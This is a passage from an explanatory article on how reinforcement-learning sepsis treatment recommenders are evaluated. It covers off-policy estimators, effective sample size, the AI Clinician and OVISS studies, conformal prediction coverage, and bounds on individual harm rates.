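With n patients, the estimate is (1/n) Σ wᵢRᵢ. It is correct on average if both assumptions hold and the probabilities used for the doctors' treatment choices are right. Researchers have to estimate those probabilities from the same records, and errors in them multiply from one treatment step to the next.

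The estimate also varies widely. Gottesman and colleagues obtained values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. Researchers therefore usually divide by the total weight instead of n, which gives Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ. This version, called weighted importance sampling, stays within the range of the observed returns but introduces some bias, which shrinks as the amount of data grows.

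### How many patients the estimate uses

A few patients can end up with nearly all the weight. The effective sample size measures this:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the actual number of patients when all the weights are equal. Suppose five patients have weights 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 4.5. The weights add up to 5 and their squares to 20.42, so the effective sample size is 5²/20.42, or about 1.2. If the patient with weight 4.5 survived, for a return of +100, and those with weights 0.1 and 0.4 died, for −100 each, the policy's estimated value is +80. If the patient with weight 4.5 had also died, the estimate would have been −100.

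When a policy recommends exactly one action in each state, a record that departs from it even once gets a weight of zero, so few records of long treatments count toward the estimate. If doctors have a 50% chance of matching the policy at each of ten decisions, the chance that a record matches throughout is (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 1,024. At that rate, about three of the 3,417 admissions that Komorowski and colleagues set aside to score their policies would match. The records average about 14 steps, which lowers the chance to one in 16,384, or about one patient in the entire Boston dataset.

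Of 3,855 test patients in Gottesman and colleagues' experiment, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight under the trained policy, so the effective sample size averaged at most 25. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action left only 167 patients with a non-zero weight. One of the weighted estimators ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others, because the only patients left in its calculation were those well enough to need neither fluids nor vasopressors.

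Komorowski and colleagues tried to avoid zero weights by softening their policy. For the evaluation, the policy took the recommended action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. Every record then has some weight, but often a negligible one. If the 1% is spread evenly, each mismatched step makes a record's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would, other things being equal. A count of non-zero weights would therefore include every record, even though the effective sample size would hardly change.

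### Predicting outcomes instead

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids weights by training a model to predict outcomes. The model estimates Q(s, a), the expected return if a patient in state s receives action a and the new policy makes every decision afterwards. Researchers start with a rough guess and refit the model repeatedly until, across all the recorded steps,

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ Σ π_new(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

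where r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and the sum runs over the possible next actions. The policy's value is the average prediction for patients at the start of their records. Every recorded step contributes, including steps from patients whose doctors later departed from the policy, so the estimates are much more stable.

However, the right-hand side includes predictions for actions that doctors rarely took in the next state. The model has to extrapolate there, and any error carries back to the estimates for earlier steps. A confidence interval may then be narrow only because the model makes the same mistake whichever patients are included. Gottesman and colleagues found that a related method, which simulates patients from estimated transition probabilities, severely overestimated the value of their policy. It estimated a value of about 70, although saving every patient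 would have been worth only about 50, given the discount factor and the usual length of stay.

A doubly robust estimator uses outcome predictions and corrects them with importance weights. For a single decision, it is the average over patients of

Q(s, new) + w × [R − Q(s, a)]

where Q(s, new) is the predicted return under the new policy and the bracket is the prediction error for the treatment the patient actually received. If the model predicts a return of 60 for a recommended treatment but patients who received it averaged 40, the correction brings the estimate down to 40. For a series of decisions, researchers apply a similar correction at each step.

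With enough data, a doubly robust estimate is right if either the outcome model or the estimated probabilities of the doctors' treatment choices are right. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too. Its correction to the outcome model uses the same weights as before, so with an effective sample size of two, about two patients determine the correction. In Gottesman and colleagues' experiment, the trained policy appeared better than the doctors under a doubly robust estimator, but not under a weighted estimator with no outcome model. They attribute the difference partly to overly optimistic predictions from the outcome model. None of these methods can correct for unrecorded reasons for treatment.

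### The AI Clinician's score

Komorowski and colleagues trained 500 policies on different random selections of the Boston data. They scored each policy by weighted importance sampling on the patients left out of its training, and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound. Picking the best of 500 noisy scores favours policies that scored well by chance, so the fairer test is the one on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units across the United States. In that test, the doctors' policy had a median estimated value of 56.9 and the AI Clinician's policy had one of 84.5.

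These values convert roughly into death rates. If a share m of patients die, the average return is about 0.87 × (100 − 200m), where 0.87 is the discount over a typical record. In these hospitals 16.4% of patients died, so the doctors should score about 58, which is close to the reported figure. By the same formula, the AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to a death rate below 2%. Even with no discount, the rate would be below 8%, less than half the actual rate. Better doses of fluid and vasopressor seem unlikely to save that many people. Half of the resampled estimates lay between 84.3 and 87.7, near the maximum possible score, as one would expect if a few survivors had most of the statistical weight.

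The result also depended on how the researchers modelled the doctors. They kept the AI policy fixed and estimated the doctors' policy in 500 ways. The AI Clinician's lower confidence bound was above the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of these estimates.

In a 2019 critique, Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the AI Clinician. In most of their runs, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors, and they argued that the same bias towards healthy patients favoured the AI Clinician. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that the no-drug score was misleading, but replied that the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give, so its score cannot benefit from untreated patients in the same way. This is a fair answer to that charge, but a policy that recommends plenty of treatment can still have a score that depends on a few untypical patients. Komorowski and colleagues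 also acknowledged that little can be inferred where the AI Clinician's policy differs from the doctors'.

Jeter and colleagues also examined how well the AI Clinician's transition probabilities fitted the data. Komorowski and colleagues had run 2.5 million simulated patients through the model and obtained a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records. But the simulated patients followed the doctors' policy, so the close match is little evidence that the model can predict what would happen under a different policy.

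Other parts of the critique were weaker. Jeter and colleagues trained a different model on 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, which removed the decision about whether to start treatment. They also emphasized one patient whose blood pressure stayed near 50 for more than ten hours, but a single unusual case is poor evidence about a policy.

### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

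Doctors add the hormone vasopressin when norepinephrine alone is not keeping a patient's blood pressure up, but trials offer little guidance on when to start it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to find a rule for when to start. The study is much stronger than the early sepsis work. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the model decides whether to start vasopressin or wait. The researchers tested it on three outside datasets.

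| Data | Years | Hospitals | Patients | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, San Francisco | 2012–2023 | 5 | 3,608 | Training |
| Same hospitals | 2012–2023 | 5 | 628 | Internal validation |
| MIMIC-IV, Boston | 2008–2019 | 1 | 3,056 | External validation |
| eICU, across the US | 2014–2015 | 208 | 910 | External validation |
| University of Pittsburgh | 2018–2020 | 18 | 6,251 | External validation |

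The learned rule recommends vasopressin earlier and far more often than doctors gave it. The figures below are for the external datasets, and every row except the first gives a median at the time vasopressin starts.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (micrograms/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
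| Organ-failure score (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule's return, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% interval 15 to 52). In the internal validation set alone, the difference was 15 points (interval −48 to 129). These points measure the study's reward, not deaths. To estimate the effect on mortality, Kalimouttou and colleagues compared patients whose treatment matched the rule in a given hour with patients whose treatment didn't, weighting the patients to adjust for recorded differences. Matching the rule was associated with 19% lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

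This analysis is a careful comparison of patients who happened to receive the recommended treatment with patients who didn't. Nobody assigned patients to follow the rule, so the result depends on how well the recorded variables explain the doctors' decisions. The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors dealt with it. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal for intensive-care doctors, notes that they also lacked heart ultrasound findings and capillary refill, a bedside check of how quickly blood returns to the skin after pressure. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that early vasopressin may partly reflect closer monitoring, which could improve outcomes. A hospital that adopted the rule would give vasopressin earlier but might not monitor patients more closely.

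Matching the rule was also associated with less than half the odds of needing dialysis (odds ratio 0.47). The Bottom Line notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths and little benefit for the kidneys. Those trials did not test this rule, so they do not directly contradict this result, but such a large association makes confounding more likely.

Kalimouttou and colleagues measured how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that such a factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome, beyond the recorded variables, to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio RR above 1 it is

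E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Inverting the odds ratio of 0.81 and taking the square root, the usual approximation when deaths are common, gives a risk ratio of 1.11. The corresponding E-value is 1.46, which matches the published figure. The same calculation for 0.91, the end of the interval nearest to no effect, gives an E-value of about 1.27. An unrecorded factor of that strength would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant, and the timing of surgery to remove an infection could plausibly be that strong.

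They also ran falsification tests, which check for effects that should not exist. One tested whether following the rule was associated with deaths falling in odd rather than even time blocks, and found no significant association. This is mildly reassuring about coding errors but less so about confounding, because how ill a patient is has no obvious bearing on whether they die in an odd or even block.

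The result also lost statistical significance when the researchers changed the model's design, either by using two-hour time steps or by giving the components of the reward equal weight. According to The Bottom Line, the original reward took away 20 points for death and gave one point for each hour survived, with extra points for improvements such as lower lactate. Without those extra points, a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies after 44 hours.

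In the external validation, the association also held at other hospitals. But every external dataset ends by 2020, while the training data run to 2023, so the study did not test the rule on patients treated later than those in the training data. Under the rule, more than half the patients in the external data would have received a drug that their doctors never gave them. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that bedside use would need randomised trials.

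### What fixed time steps do to the test

All these methods assume that the data accurately show what doctors saw and did. But 43 of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had first rearranged the records into equal time steps, and four-hour steps are standard in sepsis research. To see how this affects the data, the reviewers examined the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. When glucose was high and staff raised the insulin, they typically did so after 14 minutes.

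Suppose a patient's glucose is high at 10:05 and a nurse raises the insulin at 10:19. In a dataset with a time step from 8:00 to noon, both events fall in the same step. Researchers often pair each action with measurements from the previous step, so that the model can't use information from after the decision. The data then show normal glucose, then more insulin, then high glucose, so the reading that prompted the extra insulin looks like its result. This reversal affected over 70% of such pairs, and wider steps made the problem worse.

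Frost and colleagues then ran a simulated trial to compare policies' estimated values with their actual performance. They used 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes from a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. A trained program simulated a competent but imperfect clinician, changing the insulin at random intervals between ten minutes and two hours. The researchers kept one copy of the resulting records with the original timing and converted other copies to time steps of ten minutes, two hours and four hours. They trained policies on each version with three learning algorithms and tested them on virtual patients not used in training.

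All the policies trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician whose records they had learned from, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timing. For policies trained on two- or four-hour steps, fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Its predictions were reasonably accurate with the original timing. The errors therefore came from the prepared data, and a different estimator applied to the same data could easily produce them too.

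The simulation may exaggerate the problem. It has few variables, and its decision times are random, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient gets worse. The researchers also didn't test the kind of algorithm the AI Clinician uses, which plans with estimated transition probabilities. But norepinephrine acts within minutes, so four-hour steps are likely to mix up cause and effect in sepsis too.

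### Language-model policies

Free-text advice has no action probabilities, so importance weighting can't be applied to it. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. They trained a small language model to predict which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor a doctor would choose, and restricted its output so that every combination has an exact probability. At each four-hour step, the language model generates eight suggestions and a separate numerical model picks the one with the best predicted outcome, favoring suggestions on which its two internal estimates agree.

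Pei and colleagues tested the system on the records of 500 Boston patients, scoring survival as +1 and death as −1, and published the weight diagnostics with the results.

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Fitted Q-evaluation | Effective sample size (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors (estimated) | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| Random doses | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |
| Numerical reinforcement learning | −0.517 | 0.646 | 1.0 |
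| Language model before training on doctors' choices | 0.181 | 0.308 | 2.1 |
| Full system | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |

The full system scored higher than the doctors on both estimates. On the doubly robust estimate, the difference was 0.214, with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300. However, the effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient accounted for two-thirds of the weight. The researchers had also limited the ratio at each step to between 1/20 and 20, and 47% of the ratios hit this limit. For random doses and for numerical reinforcement learning, the two estimates had opposite signs. The doubly robust value for random doses is impossible because it is below −1, the lowest score a policy could get even if every patient died.

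The death rates are again a useful check. In this group, 15.2% of patients died. After a rough allowance for discounting, a value of 0.881 would mean that only about 2% would have died under the new policy. Fitted Q-evaluation gives a less extreme estimate, but it seems to undervalue the doctors' decisions, giving 0.567 when their patients' actual outcomes imply roughly 0.64. That error is more than half as large as the method's estimate of the new system's improvement over the doctors.

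Numerical models, like language models, can have low effective sample sizes. Pei and colleagues trained one only to imitate doctors, and its effective sample size was 2.46 because small departures from the estimate of the doctors' policy multiply over a patient's stay. They cite a study of sedative dosing in which the effective sample size was 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions.

At a second hospital, in Beijing, the researchers kept the language model fixed but retrained the numerical parts on local data and evaluated only the vasopressor dose. The advantage over doctors fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. To keep the weights usable, they blended each policy with the local doctors' policy. They required an effective sample size of at least ten patients or a tenth of the validation group, whichever was larger, and generally allowed no patient more than a tenth of the total weight.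 This is a sensible precaution, but the estimate applies to the blended policy, so a hospital could rely on it only if it used that policy.

### A working checklist

A developer can work through these checks before asking a hospital to consider the policy, and a hospital can ask for the results.

- Use several estimators that fail in different ways, such as weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation. Run each on the doctors' own policy first, where the right answer is available, and convert the results into death rates. If the estimators disagree about whether the policy beats the doctors, the question remains open. If they agree, they may still share a mistake, and for this reason Zhao treats agreement as a diagnostic.
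- Report the effective sample size, the largest share of the weight that any one patient carries, and the proportion of weights that hit a limit. Describe the patients with the most weight, including how long they stayed. There is no accepted minimum, but the limits that Pei and colleagues set in Beijing are a reasonable place to start.
- Score some simple baselines in the same way, including no treatment, random doses and the doctors' most common action. If an obviously bad policy does well, the estimator is at fault. Add a rule that a doctor could remember. Kalimouttou and colleagues tried three, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4, and all were associated with higher mortality than the doctors' actual decisions.
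- Test the unchanged policy at other hospitals and, separately, in later years. A random split puts patients from every year in both training and test data, which hides changes in practice. A developer could train on records up to 2022, test on the same hospitals' patients from 2023 to 2025, and then test on recent patients from a hospital that supplied no training data. The doctors' probabilities have to be estimated again at each site, but retraining the recommender creates a new policy. The AI Clinician's second set of records (2003 to 2016) overlaps with its training years (2001 to 2012), so it is mainly a test of place.
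- Repeat the analysis for subgroups, including medically complex patients, and give an effective sample size for each. Kalimouttou and colleagues found no significant differences by sex, race or age, but small subgroups can easily hide real ones.
- Estimate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to remove the benefit, using the end of the interval nearest to no effect. Then ask clinicians whether they can name one that strong. Choose falsification tests that the suspected confounder would actually make the policy fail.
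- Change the reward and the length of the time steps, and retrain. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, kept the learning algorithm fixed and replaced the usual outcome-based rewards with one derived from discharge summaries. The new policy was associated with faster recovery from shock and more days without organ support, while mortality was similar. A test that counted only deaths would have missed the difference. If small changes to the reward produce very different advice, clinicians need to agree on what the policy should aim for before anyone chooses between the versions.

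## What error rates can be promised to clinicians

A developer who tells clinicians that a recommender is "wrong less than 1% of the time" could be referring to any of three error rates. The unsafe rate is how often the advice breaks a written safety rule. The miss rate is how often a patient's outcome falls outside the range the recommender predicted. The harm rate is how often the advice leaves a patient worse off.

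The unsafe rate, miss rate and harm rate can differ widely. A vasopressor dose may satisfy every rule and still kill a patient who would have survived on a lower one. The rates also require different evidence. Developers can measure the unsafe rate on any suitable set of records, because checking a dose against a rule takes only the patient's readings at the time. To measure the miss rate, they have to wait for the outcome, which they learn only for the treatment the patient received. The harm rate depends on two outcomes for the same patient, one of which never happens. The confidence interval around an off-policy estimate describes uncertainty about an average result, so it doesn't measure any of these rates.

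### Counting unsafe recommendations

Suppose a developer runs the finished software on n patients, with one recommendation each, and no recommendation breaks a rule. If the true unsafe rate is p and the patients are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. With 300 patients the limit is just under 1%, so the developer can claim an unsafe rate "below 1%, with 95% confidence". A claim of "below 0.1%" needs about 3,000 patients. The 95% describes the reliability of the test rather than of any one product. If many vendors ran the 300-patient test on software with a true unsafe rate of 1%, about one in twenty would still get a clean result.

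If the test finds k unsafe recommendations, the exact limit is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i patients from n.

| Unsafe recommendations found | Upper limit with 300 patients | Patients needed for "below 1%" | Patients needed for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 | about 4,700 |
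| 2 | 2.1% | 628 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 | about 7,800 |

The developer has to finalize the software and set the number of patients before the test starts. If the developer repairs a fault the test exposed, a second run on the same 300 patients proves little, because the repair was designed around them. Adding patients until the last 300 are free of errors doesn't work either.

The choice of patients matters as much as the number. In Festor and colleagues' sepsis records, about 3% of decision points involved a blood pressure below 55, and fewer than one in a thousand met the conditions for untreated low blood volume. A random sample of 300 decisions would therefore include about nine at which the software could leave low blood pressure untreated, and probably none at which it could neglect low blood volume. Even if all nine decisions were safe, that result would be compatible with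 an unsafe rate as high as 28%. To claim an unsafe rate below 1% for a particular hazard, the developer needs about 300 patients who were exposed to it, and usually has to search the records to find them.

### Repeated decisions and subgroups

At about 14 four-hour steps per patient, the AI Clinician would make about 4,200 recommendations for 300 patients. Putting 4,200 into the rule of three gives a limit of 0.07%. That is too optimistic, because a patient whom the model misjudges at noon will often still be misjudged at four o'clock. A rough correction for N patients with m recommendations each is

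effective number = N × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between failures in the same patient. If ρ is 0, all 4,200 recommendations count. If it is 0.5, they are worth 560 independent ones, and if it is 1, they are worth 300.

A test with no failures gives no information about ρ, so it is more cautious to count patients rather than recommendations. The claim then becomes "fewer than 1% of patients will receive any unsafe advice during their stay". This is probably closer to what a clinician wants to know, and it can differ a lot from the rate per recommendation. If 1% of recommendations are unsafe and failures are independent, 13% of patients who receive 14 recommendations will get at least one unsafe one. Patients in the same hospital aren't fully independent either, since a faulty laboratory feed can affect all of them at once.

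Each patient subgroup needs its own error limit. If a test of 3,000 patients finds no unsafe advice, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of unsafe advice is about 0.1%. If 120 of those patients have advanced kidney disease, the limit for that group is about 2.5%.

If a developer reports 95% upper limits on the error rate for ten separate subgroups, there can be a 40% chance that at least one limit is too low. Using 99.5% confidence for each subgroup keeps that chance to at most 5%, but each subgroup then needs about 530 patients with no errors to support a claim of "below 1%". Some subgroups are too rare for that. For these, the developer can report the number of patients tested and the resulting wide limit, or exclude the subgroup from the intended use.

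### Putting an interval around a predicted outcome

Some recommenders predict a number, such as a patient's HbA1c after a year on a drug. Conformal prediction adds an interval around that number. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps.

1. Divide past patients at random into a training set and a calibration set, and train the model on the training set only.
2. Predict the outcome for each of the n calibration patients and record the size of the error.
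3. Choose a tolerated miss rate α. Sort the errors and find the kth smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call this error q.
4. For each new patient, report the prediction plus or minus q.

With 99 calibration patients and a 10% miss rate, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 11 mmol/mol and the model predicts an HbA1c of 58, the interval runs from 47 to 69.

The method works because of a simple fact about rankings. If the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration patients, the new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all the errors are sorted. The chance that it is among the k smallest is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which gives

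1 − α ≤ P(outcome falls in the interval) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper bound assumes that no two errors are exactly equal. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the intervals will be wide. For a yes-or-no outcome, the software reports a set of labels instead of an interval, and the set may contain one label, both or neither.

The probability in this formula, called coverage, is an average over both possible calibration sets and patients. Because it averages over calibration sets, the coverage that one hospital gets will vary around 90%, typically by about four percentage points with 60 calibration patients and about one with 1,000. Because it averages over patients, coverage can be much lower for some of them. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients are routine cases whose intervals are right 95% of the time, and the other 100 have several failing organs and intervals that are right 45% of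 the time. Then 855 + 45 = 900 intervals are correct, which meets the promised 90%, but the intervals are wrong 55% of the time for the patients who most need a reliable prediction.

A clinician who sees a 90% interval will naturally assume that the 90% applies to the patient being treated. Developers can make the rate more specific to that patient by calibrating separately within a group the patient belongs to, provided they have enough patients from the group. They can't calibrate for one individual, because there is no set of identical patients to calibrate on.

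Calibrating a prediction interval for outcomes on drug A requires data from patients who took drug A, so confounding can distort the interval as it can distort an off-policy estimate.

The second complication is that the software selects which treatment to recommend. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) points out that intervals can be valid for each treatment separately and still fail for the one selected. Suppose the intervals for drugs A and B each miss for 10 patients in 100, and they are different patients. If the misses are cases where the software predicted too good an outcome, it will tend to recommend each drug to the ten patients that drug's interval misses. The miss rate for the recommended drug is then 20%, and with five drugs it could reach 50%.

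Zheng and Jin address this problem by calibrating on the outcome of the treatment that the decision rule selects. Their rule chooses the treatment whose worst plausible outcome is best. The method kept its promised coverage in simulations and in an email marketing experiment, but they did not test it on patients.

### How coverage fails on new data

The conformal guarantee depends on new patients resembling the calibration patients, and coverage can fall far below its target when they don't. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease in records from a hospital in Vellore, India, and used 60 patients to calibrate prediction sets that should have contained the right label 90% of the time. On 61 other patients from the same data, four models met the target and the fifth reached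 80%. On 97 patients from Boston, coverage was between 21% and 25%.

The software mostly gave no sign of trouble. One model assigned the same label to every Boston patient, probably "diseased", since it was right for 23.7% of them, exactly the share who had kidney disease by the study's definition. Another returned an empty set for over half the patients, which might have alerted someone to the problem.

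This is an extreme case. The study tested risk predictors, not treatment recommenders, and the Boston records come from a small demonstration dataset meant for trying out software. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing there, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian patients. The disease was also much less common in Boston (24% of patients against 62.5%). The Boston labels were calculated largely from creatinine, a blood measure that the models also received as an input, so the task should have been easy. The models still ranked patients only about as well as chance, which suggests that mismatched inputs caused much of the failure. But hospitals do record different data, and a developer who reports 90% coverage at one hospital has no basis for promising it at another.

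It is also hard to predict which models will fail. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks disrupted by the Covid-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77 in another. Standard statistical tests for distribution shift detected a change in all eight tasks, but their results were almost unrelated to how much coverage was lost. Models that relied heavily on a single input tended to lose more coverage, although one such model lost almost none, and the pattern was much weaker for some other types of model.

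A hospital therefore has to check coverage on its own patients. If 100 local patients have known outcomes and true coverage is 90%, the intervals will be right for 84 or fewer of them only about 4% of the time, so a result that low is good evidence that true coverage is below 90%. But a test this small would miss a fall in coverage to 85% more than half the time.

### Why a perfect trial can't measure the harm rate

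Suppose a very large randomised trial finds that 70% of patients survive on the old treatment and 75% on the new one. Each patient would survive on both treatments, on neither, only on the old one or only on the new one, and the trial can't show how many patients are in each group. The new treatment might save 5% of patients and harm nobody, or it might save more than 5% and harm some.

| Type of patient | Share if harm is lowest | Share if harm is highest |
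|---|---|---|
| Survives on either treatment | 70% | 45% |
| Survives only on the new treatment | 5% | 30% |
| Survives only on the old treatment | 0% | 25% |
| Dies on either treatment | 25% | 0% |

Both columns produce exactly the same trial results. In the second, the new treatment saves 30% of patients and kills another 25% who would otherwise have lived. Enrolling more patients would not help distinguish the two cases, because each patient still receives only one treatment. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) proved that the harm rate can be determined only in degenerate cases, for instance when the outcome under one of the treatments is certain for every kind of patient.

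What the trial does give is a range. If S_old and S_new are the two survival rates,

max(0, S_old − S_new) ≤ harm rate ≤ min(S_old, 1 − S_new)

In the example, the harm rate can be anywhere from 0% to 25%. The harm rate can't exceed the failure rate under the new treatment, so the range is narrow when bad outcomes are rare. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, the failure rate was 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it, so the harm rate was between 0.2% and 2.2%, ignoring sampling error.

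Patient features can narrow the range, because the bounds also hold within each group of similar patients and the developer can average them across groups. Suppose 80% of the patients in the example are fairly well, with survival of 85% on the old treatment and 90% on the new, and the other 20% are very ill, with survival of 10% and 15%. The overall rates are still 70% and 75%. But the new treatment can harm at most 10% of the fairly well patients, since only 10% of them die on it, and at most 10% of the very ill, since only 10% of them survive on the old one. The range for all patients therefore shrinks to 0–10%.

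Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, show that sorting patients into at most four well-chosen groups is enough to get the narrowest possible range for the harm rate. Their estimates rely only on random assignment, so a poor choice of groups widens the range but doesn't make it wrong. But splitting patients into many small groups makes the estimates noisy.

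Other methods produce a single figure by adding an assumption. If a patient's outcomes under the two treatments were independent, the harm rate in the original example would be 70% × 25% = 17.5%. If the treatment never harmed anyone, the rate would be zero. No trial data can show which assumption is right, and Liang and Wu regard conclusions that depend on such assumptions as unreliable.

### Limiting harm by treating fewer people

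Even if nobody can measure the harm rate, a developer can design a recommender to keep it below a limit. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, give a method for outcomes that are either good or bad and for a choice between treating and not treating. Their guarantee is

P(outcome under the policy is worse than the outcome without treatment) ≤ α

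so that among 1,000 new patients, a limit of 2.5% means an expected 25 harmed at most.

The developer splits data from a randomised trial, using one part to train models of the outcome with and without treatment and the rest for calibration. In the calibration data, the developer marks every treated patient who did badly, since treatment may have harmed them, and every untreated patient who did well, since treatment could have harmed them. This marks everyone whom the treatment really would harm, but also many others, which makes the method cautious. To reduce the excess, the developer uses only treated patients for some kinds of patient and only untreated ones for others, depending on which group is expected to produce fewer marks.

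The models then rank patients by expected benefit relative to possible harm. For a new patient, the software calculates

p = (1 + possible harms ranked at least as favourably as the new patient) / (1 + calibration patients)

and recommends treatment only if p ≤ α. With 399 calibration patients and a limit of 2.5%, it recommends treatment if at most nine possible harms rank as high as the new patient. One version also requires a positive expected benefit.

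For randomised data, the guarantee holds for any number of patients and however poor the models are. For ordinary patient records, it is only approximate and requires plenty of data, records of every important reason for treatment, and a correct model of either outcomes or who received treatment. In simulations, Jin and Egami's policies stayed within a 10% limit, while policies that simply maximised the average outcome went far over it. The simulated patients had the most harmful combination of outcomes that the data allowed, so policies that maximise the average outcome would probably do better in practice.

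The guarantee limits harm as a share of all patients, including those left untreated, whom the policy by definition can't harm. If the policy recommends treatment for one patient in ten, a limit of 2.5% of all patients allows up to a quarter of the treated ones to be harmed. The guarantee also doesn't count patients as harmed if they die because they didn't get a treatment that would have saved them.

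That second feature can cause extra deaths. If no feature helps predict who benefits in the trial with 70% and 75% survival, the new treatment in the worst case harms a quarter of those who get it, so a 5% limit allows the software to recommend it to at most a fifth of patients. Among 1,000 patients, 300 would die if all received the old treatment and 250 if all received the new one. Under the limit at least 290 would die, which is at least 40 more than if all received the new treatment, in order to avoid harms that may not exist.

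With good predictions, a policy can stay within its error limit while withholding treatment from fewer people. Jin and Egami applied their method to an experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. With a limit of 2.5%, the policy withheld the chatbot from 62 of 667 people.

| | Everyone treated | Conformal policy |
|---|---|---|
| People treated | 667 | 605 |
| Estimated harm (a cautious upper estimate) | 3.9% | 2.5% |
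| Good outcomes | 27.4% | 25.4% |

The policy avoided about 10 possible harms and gave up about 13 good outcomes. Both differences could be due to chance. The example isn't medical, but the outcome could easily be hospital survival. A developer who offers this guarantee should report both numbers.

Limiting the error rate in each subgroup requires calibration patients from that subgroup. With a limit of 1%, the method can't recommend treatment to anyone in a subgroup with fewer than 99 calibration patients.

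### Whether harm to individuals is the right standard

All this effort assumes that harm to individuals matters separately from the average result. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defends that view using the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% with either, but 10% of patients given the second treatment die from it when they would have recovered untreated. The paper argues that doctors would prefer the first treatment, and that software using only survival rates can't distinguish the two. A trial can't distinguish them either, because survival of 50% untreated and 80% treated is consistent with a harm rate anywhere from 0% to 20% for either treatment. The doctor would have to know how each one works.

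In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) argue against using counterfactual harm to choose treatments. Their hypothetical example has three options for latent tuberculosis and six outcomes, from death (1) to a cure without side effects (6).

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 keep latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) |
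| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients worse off than no treatment. A hospital that switched whenever the new treatment helped at least as many patients as it harmed could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though weak antibiotics fail the same test when compared with no treatment. The rule fails because it is based only on how many patients do better or worse, without considering by how much.

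Sawant and Stensrud would instead give each outcome a value and choose the treatment with the highest average value. This always produces a consistent ranking, and a trial can measure everything needed to calculate it. But the ranking depends on the values chosen. One reasonable-looking scale in their paper puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and another reverses the order.

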